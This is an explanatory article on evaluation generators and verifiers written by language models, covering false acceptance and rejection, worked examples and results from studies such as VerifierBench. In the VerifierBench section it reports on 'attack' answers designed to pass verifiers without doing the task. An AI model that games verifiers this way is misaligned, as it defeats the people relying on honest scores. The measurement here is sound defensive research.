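# Evaluation generators and verifiers written by language models, and how to check them without gold labels

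## What a model-written evaluation consists of

An evaluation, or benchmark, is a test for an AI system. Someone gives the system a set of inputs and applies a fixed rule to decide whether each output is a success. The system's score is the share of successes. These scores inform decisions about whether a new model is safe to release, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. For most of the field's history, people wrote both the inputs and the rule. In a model-written evaluation, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes them instead, often as computer programs.

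Two models therefore take part. The **author model** writes the test and the **student model** sits it. (One model can do both jobs, which causes trouble of its own.) The author model has three things to write:

- The **generator** is a program that produces test items. It starts from a random seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices, so that the same seed always gives the same item. Usually it also has a difficulty setting.
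- The **prompt template** is a text with blanks. Filling the blanks with an item gives the question that the student model reads.
- The **verifier** is a program that takes an item and an answer and returns PASS or FAIL. The more general word, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses, is "grader"; a grader can also be a person or another model.

A generator, its template and its verifier together make a **task family**, which can produce as many items as needed. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines the same three parts, but people built all 400 of its families by hand, for use in training.

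A **gold label** is a correct answer or verdict from a source that can be trusted independently of the author model, such as an expert's worked solution. Model-written evaluations often have no gold labels.

### One item, from seed to verdict

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 418 task families for training another model. In one family, for example, the model being trained must cross a square grid of numbers along the path with the lowest total.

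The generator makes a grid whose side is the difficulty level plus two, and fills every cell with a random whole number from 1 to 9. At difficulty 2 it drew this one:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The template inserts the grid into a fixed prompt that asks the student to find the minimum-cost path from top left to bottom right, moving only right or down, and to write the cost between answer tags. The student has to work out the answer in words, because the task would test little if the student could run code.

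The verifier has no stored answer. It picks the number out of the student's reply, solves the grid itself and compares the two. To solve it, the program works out for every cell the lowest total with which a path can get there. A path can enter a cell only from above or from the left, so that total is the cell's own cost plus the smaller of the two neighbouring totals:

C(i, j) = cost(i, j) + min( C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) )

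The top row has no neighbours above it, so its totals simply add up from left to right: 2, 9, 12, 13. The left column likewise gives 2, 7, 10, 11. The second cell of the second row costs 1, and the cheaper way in is from the left, at 7, which makes 8. Carrying on row by row gives:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 16 | 25 |
| 11 | 15 | 22 | **24** |

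The answer is 24. The path goes down the left side and then along the bottom, giving 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 24. A student that always steps to the neighbour with the smaller number gets 25 and receives a FAIL.

Some verifiers can check an answer without solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues point out that a program marking a Sudoku only has to check the finished grid against the rules, which is far less work than finding a solution. An author model may therefore be able to write a sound check for a problem that it could not solve, which is a large part of the approach's appeal.

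In another respect the verifier has the harder job. A solver needs only one valid solution, but a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject everything else (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *VerifierBench*). If the grid question asked for the path instead of its cost, some grids would have two correct answers, because two paths tie for the lowest cost. A verifier that accepted only the first path it found would fail a student that gave the other.

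### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a **false acceptance** when it returns PASS on an answer that does not satisfy the task, and a **false rejection** when it returns FAIL on an answer that does.

The grid verifier printed by He and colleagues accepts only digits between the answer tags, so a student that leaves a space before its 24 gets FAIL. This is a false rejection if the point is to measure path-finding, though one can argue that the student should have followed the format. Real evaluations have the same kind of fault. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research, partly because the grader required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. After Anthropic fixed this and several other problems and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, it scored 95%. We can't tell from those figures how much of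 the rise came from fixing the rounding fault alone.

Sometimes the template and the verifier each look reasonable but disagree. The same guide describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which the instructions set a target score but the grading code required a score above it, so models that did as instructed failed. The grid question has a small mismatch of this kind, because its wording leaves unclear whether the cost of the starting cell counts. Most readers would assume that it does, but a student that leaves it out gets 22, and the verifier fails it.

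Two rates summarise a verifier's errors. The true positive rate, or **TPR**, is the share of valid answers that it passes. The true negative rate, or **TNR**, is the share of invalid answers that it fails. Take 200 answers to grid questions, and suppose that somebody has worked out by hand which are right (the counts are invented):

| | PASS | FAIL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 90 | 30 (false rejections) | 120 |
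| Invalid answers | 4 (false acceptances) | 76 | 80 |

Here the TPR is 90/120, or 75%, and the TNR is 76/80, or 95%. Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier that fails every answer has a TNR of 100%. Yin and colleagues therefore combine them as TPR + TNR − 100, which gives 70 in this case and 0 for any verifier that always gives the same verdict. They give no credit when a verifier crashes or runs out of time. The share of correct verdicts, here 166 out of 200 or 83%, is less useful because it doesn't distinguish failing right answers from passing wrong ones, and it changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. The distinction matters in practice, because all 19 models that Yin and colleagues tested wrote verifiers with a lower TPR than TNR.

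### Why one verifier fault is worse than one wrong key

A typo in an ordinary answer key for 1,000 grids, such as 25 instead of 24, makes one item wrong and changes a student's score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

If the author model gets one index wrong in the solving program, the program may skip every path that starts with a move to the right. On the grid above, this error would go unnoticed because the lowest-cost path starts downward, so the program still returns 24. If the grid is flipped along its diagonal, so that rows become columns, the lowest cost is still 24, but the path now starts to the right and the program returns 27. A student that answers 24 then gets FAIL, and one that answers 27 gets PASS.

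Because the generator fills the cells at random, the path with the lowest total is as likely to start rightward as downward. Setting aside ties, the slip spoils a little under half of all grids. Drawing more grids would help with random noise but not with this slip, because the new grids go wrong at the same rate.

Yin and colleagues found both kinds of error when they assembled their benchmark from the official verifiers of existing ones, and they had to discard 45 of 267 tasks. They discarded five because individual answer keys were wrong. They discarded another 35 because of a single fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passed. Correcting a shared fault like this one fixes every item it affected.

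### Why developers hand this work to models

One obvious reason to have models write evaluations is cost. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), GPT-4o wrote task families in Python, with either a scoring program or a model as judge, for about ten cents per task. Human work costs more. To build SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for models to fix, 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate problems and discarded 68.3% of them. Zeng and colleagues put the cost of one conventional training set of mathematics problems at about $138,000. These figures are not directly comparable, partly because the ten cents pays for a task and its scoring method but not for any assurance that the scoring is right.

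A second reason is memorisation. Public test questions end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answer will do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every model tested, from OpenAI and two competitors, could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A generator mostly removes this problem. There are 9¹⁶ possible 4×4 grids, nearly two quadrillion, so a student will not have seen the one it gets, though it may well have practised the method.

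Tests also stop being useful quickly as models improve. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. Generators help less with this than one might hope. The 14 benchmarks that used templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the 46 that did not. New items are not necessarily hard, so someone still has to raise the difficulty.

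OpenAI has asked for tests written by experienced software developers rather than by models, with models helping to look for faults. The request came after OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* recounts.

### From writing questions to writing the code that marks them

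Early model-written evaluations consisted of questions. In 2022 Perez and colleagues published a dataset of evaluation questions, some of them written by a language model. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a review from October 2024, lists many faults in the dataset, including hallucinated content, missing answer choices and choices that gave hints, and finds quality problems in the human-written part too. Other early results were better. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), people rated model-written questions about story characters' beliefs higher than crowd-sourced questions and about as high as questions written by researchers. In both cases the model produced text that a person could read and judge.

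Code that marks answers has a separate origin, in training. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write puzzles that consist only of a checking function. In one, the solver must find a number that gives 174,653 when added to 50,000. The verifier cannot be wrong about the task, because the checking function is the whole statement of the puzzle and there is no English version for it to contradict. Adding a prompt template removes this guarantee, because the task is then stated in both words and code.

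By 2025, models were writing such code for evaluations. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model invent games, describe them in words and then program them. They scored the models being tested by how often each beat an opponent trained on the game. If the program does not match the description, the tested model is playing by rules it was not given. Researchers, including Yin and colleagues, have since begun to study verifiers themselves.

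### The missing answer key

A programmer normally tests a program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. For a verifier, the inputs are students' answers and the outputs are verdicts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model writes a verifier, the answers to be judged do not exist yet, and neither do their labels. The author model can make up some answers and label them itself, but those labels rest on the same understanding of the task as the code. If the model misread the task as requiring every path to start downward, it would label 27 as correct for the flipped grid, and its verifier would pass the test.

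A patient person can check the answer for the 4×4 grid by adding up all 20 possible paths. The top difficulty that He and colleagues use is a 7×7 grid with 924 paths, where most people would rather trust the formula. That is reasonable for a textbook problem with a well-known solution, but a task family that the author model has just invented has no such solution to rely on.

Zhang et al. and Yin et al. both score generated verifiers against the official verifiers of existing benchmarks, and both groups had to audit the official verifiers first, because these can also be wrong. A year after experts screened SWE-bench Verified, 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. A new task family has no official verifier to score against.

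Without gold labels, the students' scores are poor evidence of whether a verifier is right. A lenient verifier inflates the scores and a strict one deflates them, but they look ordinary either way. Scores are very informative only when they are extreme. If a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model.

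## How the author model produces the code and the labels

The grid question came out of a pipeline in which a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does nearly all the work. He and colleagues run it in five stages:

1. The model looks at one problem from each part of two existing reasoning benchmarks and proposes topics of one or two words, such as "Date Calculation". This gave about 100 keywords. He and colleagues added some algorithm topics by hand, such as "Knapsack Problem", and removed topics that a program could not mark.
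2. For each keyword they prompt the model eight times. Each time it invents a task and writes three Python functions, which serve as the generator, the prompt template and the verifier.
3. The same model then reviews the task twice. It first reads the code. Either the verifier must work without a stored answer, or the task must be easy for a computer and hard by hand. It then reads sample questions at every difficulty level and looks for missing information, ambiguity and loopholes. A task that fails goes back with a list of its faults for one revision, and He and colleagues discard it if it fails again.
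4. The surviving code generates items at difficulty levels 1 to 5. This step needs no model.
5. The model attempts the questions and the verifiers mark its answers. He and colleagues keep a family only if the success rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises, which left 418 of roughly 800.

Only this one model ever checks whether a verdict is right. For example, the faulty grid solver skips every path starting to the right because of a wrong index. The model might notice the index when it reviews the code. If it doesn't, the last stage is unlikely to catch the error, because success rates can fall on bigger grids whether or not the answer key is correct.

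### The same machinery for training and for tests

He et al. built the pipeline to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 16,000 items. Training tolerates some faults that an evaluation cannot. For example, their training algorithm ignores a verifier that fails every answer, because it gives the model nothing to learn from. In an evaluation, the same verifier would lower every student's score.

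Otherwise, the two uses need much the same parts. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes command-line tasks for training, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoBenchmark, a pipeline that writes benchmarks. Both package their tasks in the Harbor format. With AutoBenchmark, a person states the aim in one sentence, and an AI agent then decides what the student sees, what an ideal answer contains and how to give partial credit. The agent also writes a reference solution to show that the task is solvable. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol runs every stage of generation, and the same two models rate the quality of the results.

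These pipelines differ most in where the verdict comes from, and each source of verdicts has its own typical fault.

### Comparing with an answer that the model wrote

The simplest verifier compares the student's answer with one that the author model worked out. Suppose the question is how many days pass between 14 March and 2 June. The answer is 80, but an author model that counts both end dates will write 81 into the key, and every student that answers correctly will fail.

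Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, measured how often such keys are wrong. They had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, divide mathematics into 78 skills and write 8,529 problems with solutions. In a separate pass the same model checked each solution and rejected those that it judged wrong. A student gets a point if its answer matches the reference. People then solved 180 of the problems themselves and compared:

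| | Model kept the solution | Model rejected the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Solution right | 158 | 14 |
| Solution wrong | 1 | 7 |

Before the check, 8 of the 180 solutions were wrong (4.4%). Of the 159 the model kept, one was wrong. This is a good result, but eight wrong solutions are too few to tell how reliably the check catches errors. The 14 correct solutions the model rejected matter less, but they may not be a random selection. For example, Afkanpour and colleagues found that their software cut off answers that ran over several lines, which led the model to reject valid problems.

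Each problem has its own key instead of coming from a generator, so one mistake spoils one problem and not a whole family. But the test can't measure ability far beyond o4-mini's. If a problem is too hard for o4-mini, either the check removes it or the key is likely to be wrong, in which case a more able student loses points for a correct answer. Afkanpour and colleagues name the reliance on one model as a limitation and suggest a panel of different models instead.

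Open-ended tasks, such as summarising a research paper, have no single correct answer. For these tasks, the design passes the question, the reference solution and the student's reply to a judge model, which scores the reply and may be the author model itself. All 180 checked problems were mathematics with definite answers, so the low error rate is not evidence of the judge's accuracy.

### Running a solver that the model wrote

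The grid verifier computes its answer key instead of storing one. This avoids arithmetic mistakes and lets one program cover every item, but the program may return a wrong answer that looks like a solution.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested solvers that three models wrote for 100 problems in scheduling, packing, routing and similar areas, running them on 4,577 instances. When the models had to write the whole search in plain Python, the share of returned answers that passed a reference verifier was 85.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Handing the search to an established solver raised these shares to between 84% and 89%. Some of the wrong answers met every condition of the problem but were not the best possible, because the program used an approximation. When the prompt also asked for efficient code, DeepSeek-V3.2's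 share fell to 51.9%, while the other two models' shares barely changed.

These problems are much harder than a textbook grid, so the rates don't apply to it. The mechanism does, because the need to mark large items quickly can lead the author model to use the same shortcuts. If the grid solver always stepped to the neighbour with the smaller number, its answer key would be 25, and the verifier would fail a student that found the true minimum of 24. Such a shortcut often gives the right answer on small items, so the fault may appear only at the higher difficulty settings.

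*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does without a model-written solver. It starts from programming-contest problems that already have several correct solutions, and the model writes only the program that generates inputs. It requires the existing solutions to agree on sample inputs and keeps only problems with a single correct output. This produced 2,739 task families from 4,973 problems. The drawback is that the method only works for problems somebody has already solved.

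### Checking the answer against the rules

Some verifiers don't need an answer key. For *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) built 128 logic problems with the help of a coding agent, each with a Python script that accepts any answer meeting the problem's conditions. In one problem, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Alice says that Bob is a knave, Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie says that Alice is a knight. The student has to work out whether each person is a knight or a knave.

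A verifier can take the student's answer and check that each of the three statements is true if its speaker is a knight and false if its speaker is a knave. The only answer that passes is that Bob is a knight and the other two are knaves, but whoever writes the verifier doesn't need to know this.

The typical fault is a missing condition. If the code leaves out Charlie's statement, a student that calls Alice a knight and the other two knaves also passes, which is a false acceptance. A condition that is in the code but not in the prompt causes false rejections.

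Models sometimes drop conditions when they translate a description into code. Some of the programs in the study by Wang and colleagues left the search to an established solver, so the model only had to write down the conditions. In an audit of 750 wrong answers from such programs, 38% occurred because the model had silently dropped one or two conditions from a long description. A rule-checking verifier requires the same translation from text into code, although the programs in the study were solvers.

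### When checking is easier than solving

A Sudoku check needs only the rules of the puzzle, so it stays valid even for students much more capable than the model that wrote it. He et al. call the difference between solving and checking the generator-verifier gap.

If the student has to submit the cheapest path and not just its cost, the verifier can confirm that the path costs 24 with six additions, but it generally has to solve the problem itself to confirm that no other path is cheaper. The same is true when an answer claims that a puzzle has no solution, or only one. The grid is easy to solve because a simple formula finds the lowest cost. But no known method is guaranteed to quickly find the shortest delivery route through several hundred addresses, so the verdict on such a route is only as reliable as the author model's solver.

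For such problems, Szeider uses a script that checks the conditions and then compares the result with a known optimum. If the stored optimum is wrong, say 25 instead of 24, a script like this fails a student that finds the better answer. A verifier that requires the path can avoid this error and report the fault in its key, because a legal path with cost 24 proves that 25 was not the minimum. The RESYN question requires only the cost, so its verifier lacks this evidence. Even with the path, the fault goes undetected until a student finds a better answer than the key.

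He and colleagues tested whether the gap matters for training. They trained the same small model in three ways and measured it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which it had scored 65.9% before:

| What decided the reward in training | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Answers that the author model reasoned out in words | 68.8% |
| Answers computed by code that the author model wrote | 74.9% |
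| Verifiers that the author model wrote | 75.2% |

Running code clearly helped, but verifiers did hardly better than computed answers. On a harder version of the benchmark, all three scored within 0.4 points of one another. I would not read this as evidence against the gap, because the pipeline also accepts verifiers that solve the item themselves, as the grid's does, so the last two rows overlap. A trained model's score is also a very indirect measure of how often the verdicts were right.

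### Planting the answer first

A generator can also choose the answer first and build the item around it. Szeider did this for many of the harder problems and found it more reliable than generating problems freely, because a planted answer guarantees that a solution exists.

A problem with a planted answer may have other correct answers. Suppose the generator draws the numbers 3, 8, 11, 14 and 20, picks out 3, 8 and 14, and asks which of the numbers add up to 25. A student may answer 11 and 14, which is also correct, but a verifier that compares the answer with the planted one will fail it. A verifier that adds up the student's numbers instead will accept either answer.

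When a question must have a unique answer, the generator has to prove that the answer is unique. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides logic puzzles in stacks of invented letters and receipts. Its generator draws the hidden facts, derives clues from them and adds clues until only one set of facts fits. A solver then searches for a second set that fits the clues, and a brute-force search checks the solver's result. If the two disagree, the generator discards the item. It also removes each clue in turn to confirm that the clue is necessary.

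Planting is less useful when the question asks for the best answer, because a planted path with a low total may not have the lowest total. A generator can guarantee the lowest total by writing 1 in every cell of the planted path and numbers from 2 to 9 everywhere else. Every path crosses seven cells, so the planted path totals 7 and any other totals at least 8. This makes the answer key certain without a solver, but the student can find the answer just by following the 1s.

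In one variant, a model writes a question to fit an existing, working program. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) does this and warns that the text may leave out a constraint, in which case the student would be solving a different problem from the one the program solves. To catch this, the pipeline has a model solve the problem from the text and compares its answer with the program's output.

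### Inspecting the final state of the software

When the student's task is to do something on a computer, the verifier can check the state in which the student leaves the computer. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used models to write 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, along with the programs that check them. In one task, the student must create a collection called Papers in the reference manager Zotero, with Vision inside it and Object Detection inside Vision. The checks confirm that the collections exist in the Zotero library and that each is in the right place, regardless of how the student created them.

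People judged 120 completed runs. The programs agreed with them on 113, and a model that judged from screenshots and the record of the student's actions agreed on 95. Some errors are hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the file. For example, one student typed "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell when the task called for two adjacent cells, which looks almost the same on screen.

These verifiers give wrong results when they look in the wrong place. In darktable, a photo editor, a student correctly tagged three images, but the verifier marked four of the ten checks as failed. It searched for the tags in one database file, but the program stored them in another, and the verifier counted the resulting error as a FAIL.

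Wei and colleagues found this fault by running an agent on 450 easy tasks and comparing the verifiers' verdicts with a model judge's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The verifier was wrong on 76 of these, and an automatic repair procedure fixed 68. Agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The method misses any error that the judge and the verifier share.

The list of checks can also be incomplete. One task is to add staccato marks, which shorten a note, to the four cello notes in bar 4 of a score and nowhere else. Two of the checks are that bar 4 contains staccato marks and that the whole score contains exactly four. A student that put them on the violin's four notes in that bar would satisfy both, so the verifier also needs to check the instrument. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because they had conditions a program could not check, such as whether an arrow in a drawing really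 connects two boxes.

An answer key can also become wrong if the state changes after the author model has written it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5.2 rebuild 149 websites, including their databases. One task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. A model-written program looks it up in the database, and the result becomes the key. Reviewers examined about 30 tasks and found that 90% were feasible but only 76% of the verifiers judged correctly. The most common cause of errors was that resetting a website filled it with different random data, so the key no longer matched the database. Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the lookup programs fixes this.

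### Filling in a rubric from the generator's settings

Grading a long answer, such as a report on a set of data, takes several criteria. If a generator made the data, it can also fill in the criteria. For example, a generator might simulate a week of temperature readings from five machines and make machine 3 overheat from hour 40. The author model writes the template "Does the report state that machine {m} began to overheat within two hours of hour {t}?" The generator fills in 3 and 40, and a judge model answers yes or no for each student's report. Nobody has to rewrite the criteria for each item, because the generator fills in the new values.

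A bug in the generator now affects both the data and the criteria. If the generator makes machine 4 overheat but records machine 3 as the one overheating, every correct report fails. The settings and the data can also disagree without a bug. If random noise hides the first few hours of overheating, a careful student may report hour 45, the best reading of the data, and lose the point because the recorded start is earlier.

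The final verdict also depends on how well the judge model reads. Lu and colleagues, who use judge models for open-ended tasks, argue that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. One can prove that a Sudoku check is sound, but one has to measure how often a model judging a report is right, and its accuracy will differ from task to task.

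## How often model-written verifiers are wrong, and in which direction

The most direct measurement is VerifierBench, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026. They give a model a task from an existing benchmark, have it write a verifier for that task, and run the verifier on answers whose correct verdicts they already know.

### How VerifierBench works

The model works inside a harness, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results until the model delivers a verifier. It sees the instruction and the environment, as a student would, plus a description of the format answers will arrive in. Yin and colleagues withhold the reference solution and their own test answers. The model has 90 minutes and can test drafts on answers it makes up.

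The 222 tasks come from six benchmarks for AI agents:

| Kind of task | What the student has to do | Tasks | Valid test answers | Invalid test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | Call the right functions with the right arguments | 95 | 734 | 2,214 |
| State | Carry out a request in a simulated system, such as a shop's order database | 80 | 642 | 769 |
| Code | Fix a bug in a software project | 47 | 190 | 444 |

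There are 4,993 test answers in total. The valid ones are a reference solution for each task and 1,344 variants, of which 840 change only the presentation and 504 reach the goal by another permitted route. The invalid ones are 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished or nearly right solutions, and 798 attacks, which are answers designed to get past a verifier without doing the task. Yin and colleagues checked all the labels in a six-part audit before using them.

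The TPR and TNR are averages that weight every task equally, and the score is again TPR + TNR − 100. It ranges from −100, for verifiers that never return a usable verdict, to 100, for perfect ones.

### More trouble with valid answers than with invalid ones

In a common harness, the 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The TPR ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and the TNR from 79.2% to 96.3%. Seven of the 19 give an idea of the spread:

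| Model | TPR | TNR | Score | Attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 | 13.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

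Even the verifiers written by Kimi K3, which had the highest TPR, passed only seven in ten valid answers. Crashes and timeouts explain some of the misses, but every model's verifiers returned an explicit FAIL for most of the valid answers they did not pass.

The kind of task matters more than the choice among the better models. Averaged over all 19, the rates are:

| Kind of task | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
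| Tool-call | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

No model reached a TPR of 50% on state tasks. The imbalance between TPR and TNR nearly disappears on tool-call tasks, where eight of the 19 models have a higher TPR than TNR. GPT-5.6-sol leads on tool-call tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on state tasks and Kimi K3 on code tasks. Tool-call tasks are probably the closest to items like the grid question, because the verifier compares a short, structured answer with an explicit request. If so, the overall TPR understates the TPR on such items, and false acceptance deserves about as much attention as false rejection.

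Across all tasks, between 0.8% and 13.6% of the attacks passed, depending on the model. On tool-call tasks, the rate reached 31.1%. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a verifier is good, because a verifier that rejects everything also lets no attack through. On code tasks, 17 models wrote verifiers that passed 0.0% of attacks (to the nearest tenth of a percent), but their scores on those tasks ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

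### The effect of the harness and of more reasoning

Yin and colleagues also ran 17 other combinations of model and harness. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the best of all 36 combinations. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 15.0 points in Google's own harness. All four GPT models they tried in OpenAI's Codex scored lower there, and GPT-5.6-sol lost 26.6 points. The harnesses differ in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so these figures don't show which of those caused the changes. A developer who picks an author model from the ranking above and then runs it in another harness may get quite different verifiers.

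More reasoning hardly helped. In a separate batch, GPT-6-astra wrote all 222 verifiers at both low and high reasoning effort. High effort changed the score by +0.5 points in the common harness and by −1.3 points in Claude Code. These changes are small because larger gains on code tasks and losses on state tasks partly cancelled out. On tool-call tasks in the common harness, the high-effort verifiers passed 63 more valid answers, but they also accepted 128 invalid answers that the low-effort verifiers had rejected, and they corrected only three of the low-effort verifiers' false acceptances.

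One possible reason the extra effort helped so little is that the agents ran out of trials. They could run code in a task's environment only 20 times. In the common harness, they reached this limit on 4 of the 127 tasks with such an environment at low effort, and on 77 at high effort. On most of the customer-service tasks, the high-effort agent had used all its trials before it started writing the verifier.

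### Verifiers that reject everything

An average TPR of 65% could mean that a typical verifier passes about two thirds of the valid answers to its task. It turns out to mean something else. For nine models, Yin and colleagues could trace each false rejection to a task, and verifiers that returned FAIL on every single answer produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of them. The verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote at low effort in the common harness divide like this:

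| Valid answers that the verifier passed | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| All | 123 |
| Some | 23 |
| None | 76 |

Of the 76 in the last row, 75 rejected every invalid answer too. Each of these contributes 0% to the average TPR and 100% to the average TNR, so they make the whole batch look both stricter and better at catching errors than the usable verifiers are. The batch as a whole has a TPR of 64.0% and a TNR of 95.0%. Taking out the 75 leaves 147 verifiers, and a little arithmetic gives their averages:

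TPR = 64.0 × 222 / 147 ≈ 97%

TNR = (95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) / 147 ≈ 92%

Among verifiers that don't reject everything, the direction reverses, and false acceptance is the more common error. The same calculation for the other three combinations of harness and effort gives a TPR of 97% to 98% and a TNR of 89% to 90%. These results come from one model, and the remaining tasks are presumably the easier ones, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

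The reversal matters for anyone building an evaluation. A verifier that rejects everything is easy to find because every student scores zero, and testing it on one answer known to be valid reveals the fault. Occasional false acceptances are harder to notice because they produce neither sign.

### Checks that the task does not justify

In the cases that Yin and colleagues traced, a capable model's verifier rejected every valid answer because its code included a condition that wasn't part of the task.

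One task takes place in a simulated bank, where the student has to submit a customer's credit card application and record the reason for closing an account. GPT-6-astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a verifier meant to catch students that also change something they were not asked to change. The verifier rejects any answer that uses a tool outside a list of permitted tools. The list omits a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the tool only reads data and appears in the task's public documentation. All nine valid test answers use this tool, and the verifier fails them all for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without running any of them. In another run, the verifier for a neighbouring task omitted the same tool and failed all nine of that task's valid answers.

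Other unjustified checks have the same character:

- In a task about an online order, a verifier had to confirm that the order contained three office items. It recognised them from a list of keywords that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two.
- A verifier for a bug in Django, a web framework, rejected every change to a file named `__init__.py`, presumably to protect the test set-up. The reference repair changes an ordinary source file with that name.
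- A verifier for DNA comparisons treated an omitted optional argument as empty text, although the documentation gives it a default value.

In each case the author model listed what a valid answer may contain, but the list was incomplete. Yin and colleagues attribute 119 false rejections to such checks, in 16 verifiers on 12 tasks. They picked these verifiers to explain failures, so the numbers don't show how common each mistake is. The agents' own trials didn't expose the problem in any of the 16 verifiers.

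Different models can also err in opposite directions on the same task. In one task, the student has to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email alone. GPT-5.6-sol's verifier tried and failed to decode the profile as structured data, and it rejected all six valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8's verifier accepted all six, but it did not properly check that the name and email were unchanged, and it accepted 12 of the 18 invalid answers. Kimi K3's verifier checked both fields and accepted only two of the 18.

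### How far the results carry over

The scores measure agreement with the reference verifiers, which may still contain errors that the audit by Yin and colleagues missed. Each model wrote only one verifier per task in each set-up, and no significance tests were run, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance. The figures on verifiers that reject everything cover only nine of the 19 models.

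Error rates could be lower or higher than these when the author model invents its own task family. In VerifierBench somebody else wrote the task, and the author model has to work out what the instructions allow. A model that invents the task can ask for a single number between answer tags, as the grid question does, which rules out most of the variation that caused these verifiers' errors. But it may also invent a task that it has not thought through, with no outside wording to check it against.

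### Test suites that miss errors

When the student's answer is a program, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the program on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Older evidence suggests that these test suites tend to be too lenient, passing programs that are wrong.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, examined LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems for which a language model produces the test inputs and a trusted solution computes the expected outputs. They submitted model-written programs that had passed these tests to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

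Ma and colleagues then collected 1,840 contest problems and about 37 wrong programs that people had submitted for each. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 wrote the test suites. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many of its tests were incorrect, and the valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. With random inputs and a trusted solution, 100 tests caught 83% of the wrong programs on one part of the collection, but they caught every wrong program for only 22% of the problems. Their method, SAGA, gives the model correct and failed programs written by people and prompts it to write tests that target the differences. With 50 tests, it caught 94% of the wrong programs, and it caught every wrong program for 41% of the problems.

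Part of the explanation is that models' mistakes resemble one another more than people's do, and a model-written suite is better at catching models' mistakes. Missed errors are still a problem when only models are being evaluated, because the programs that LeetCode rejected were written by models.

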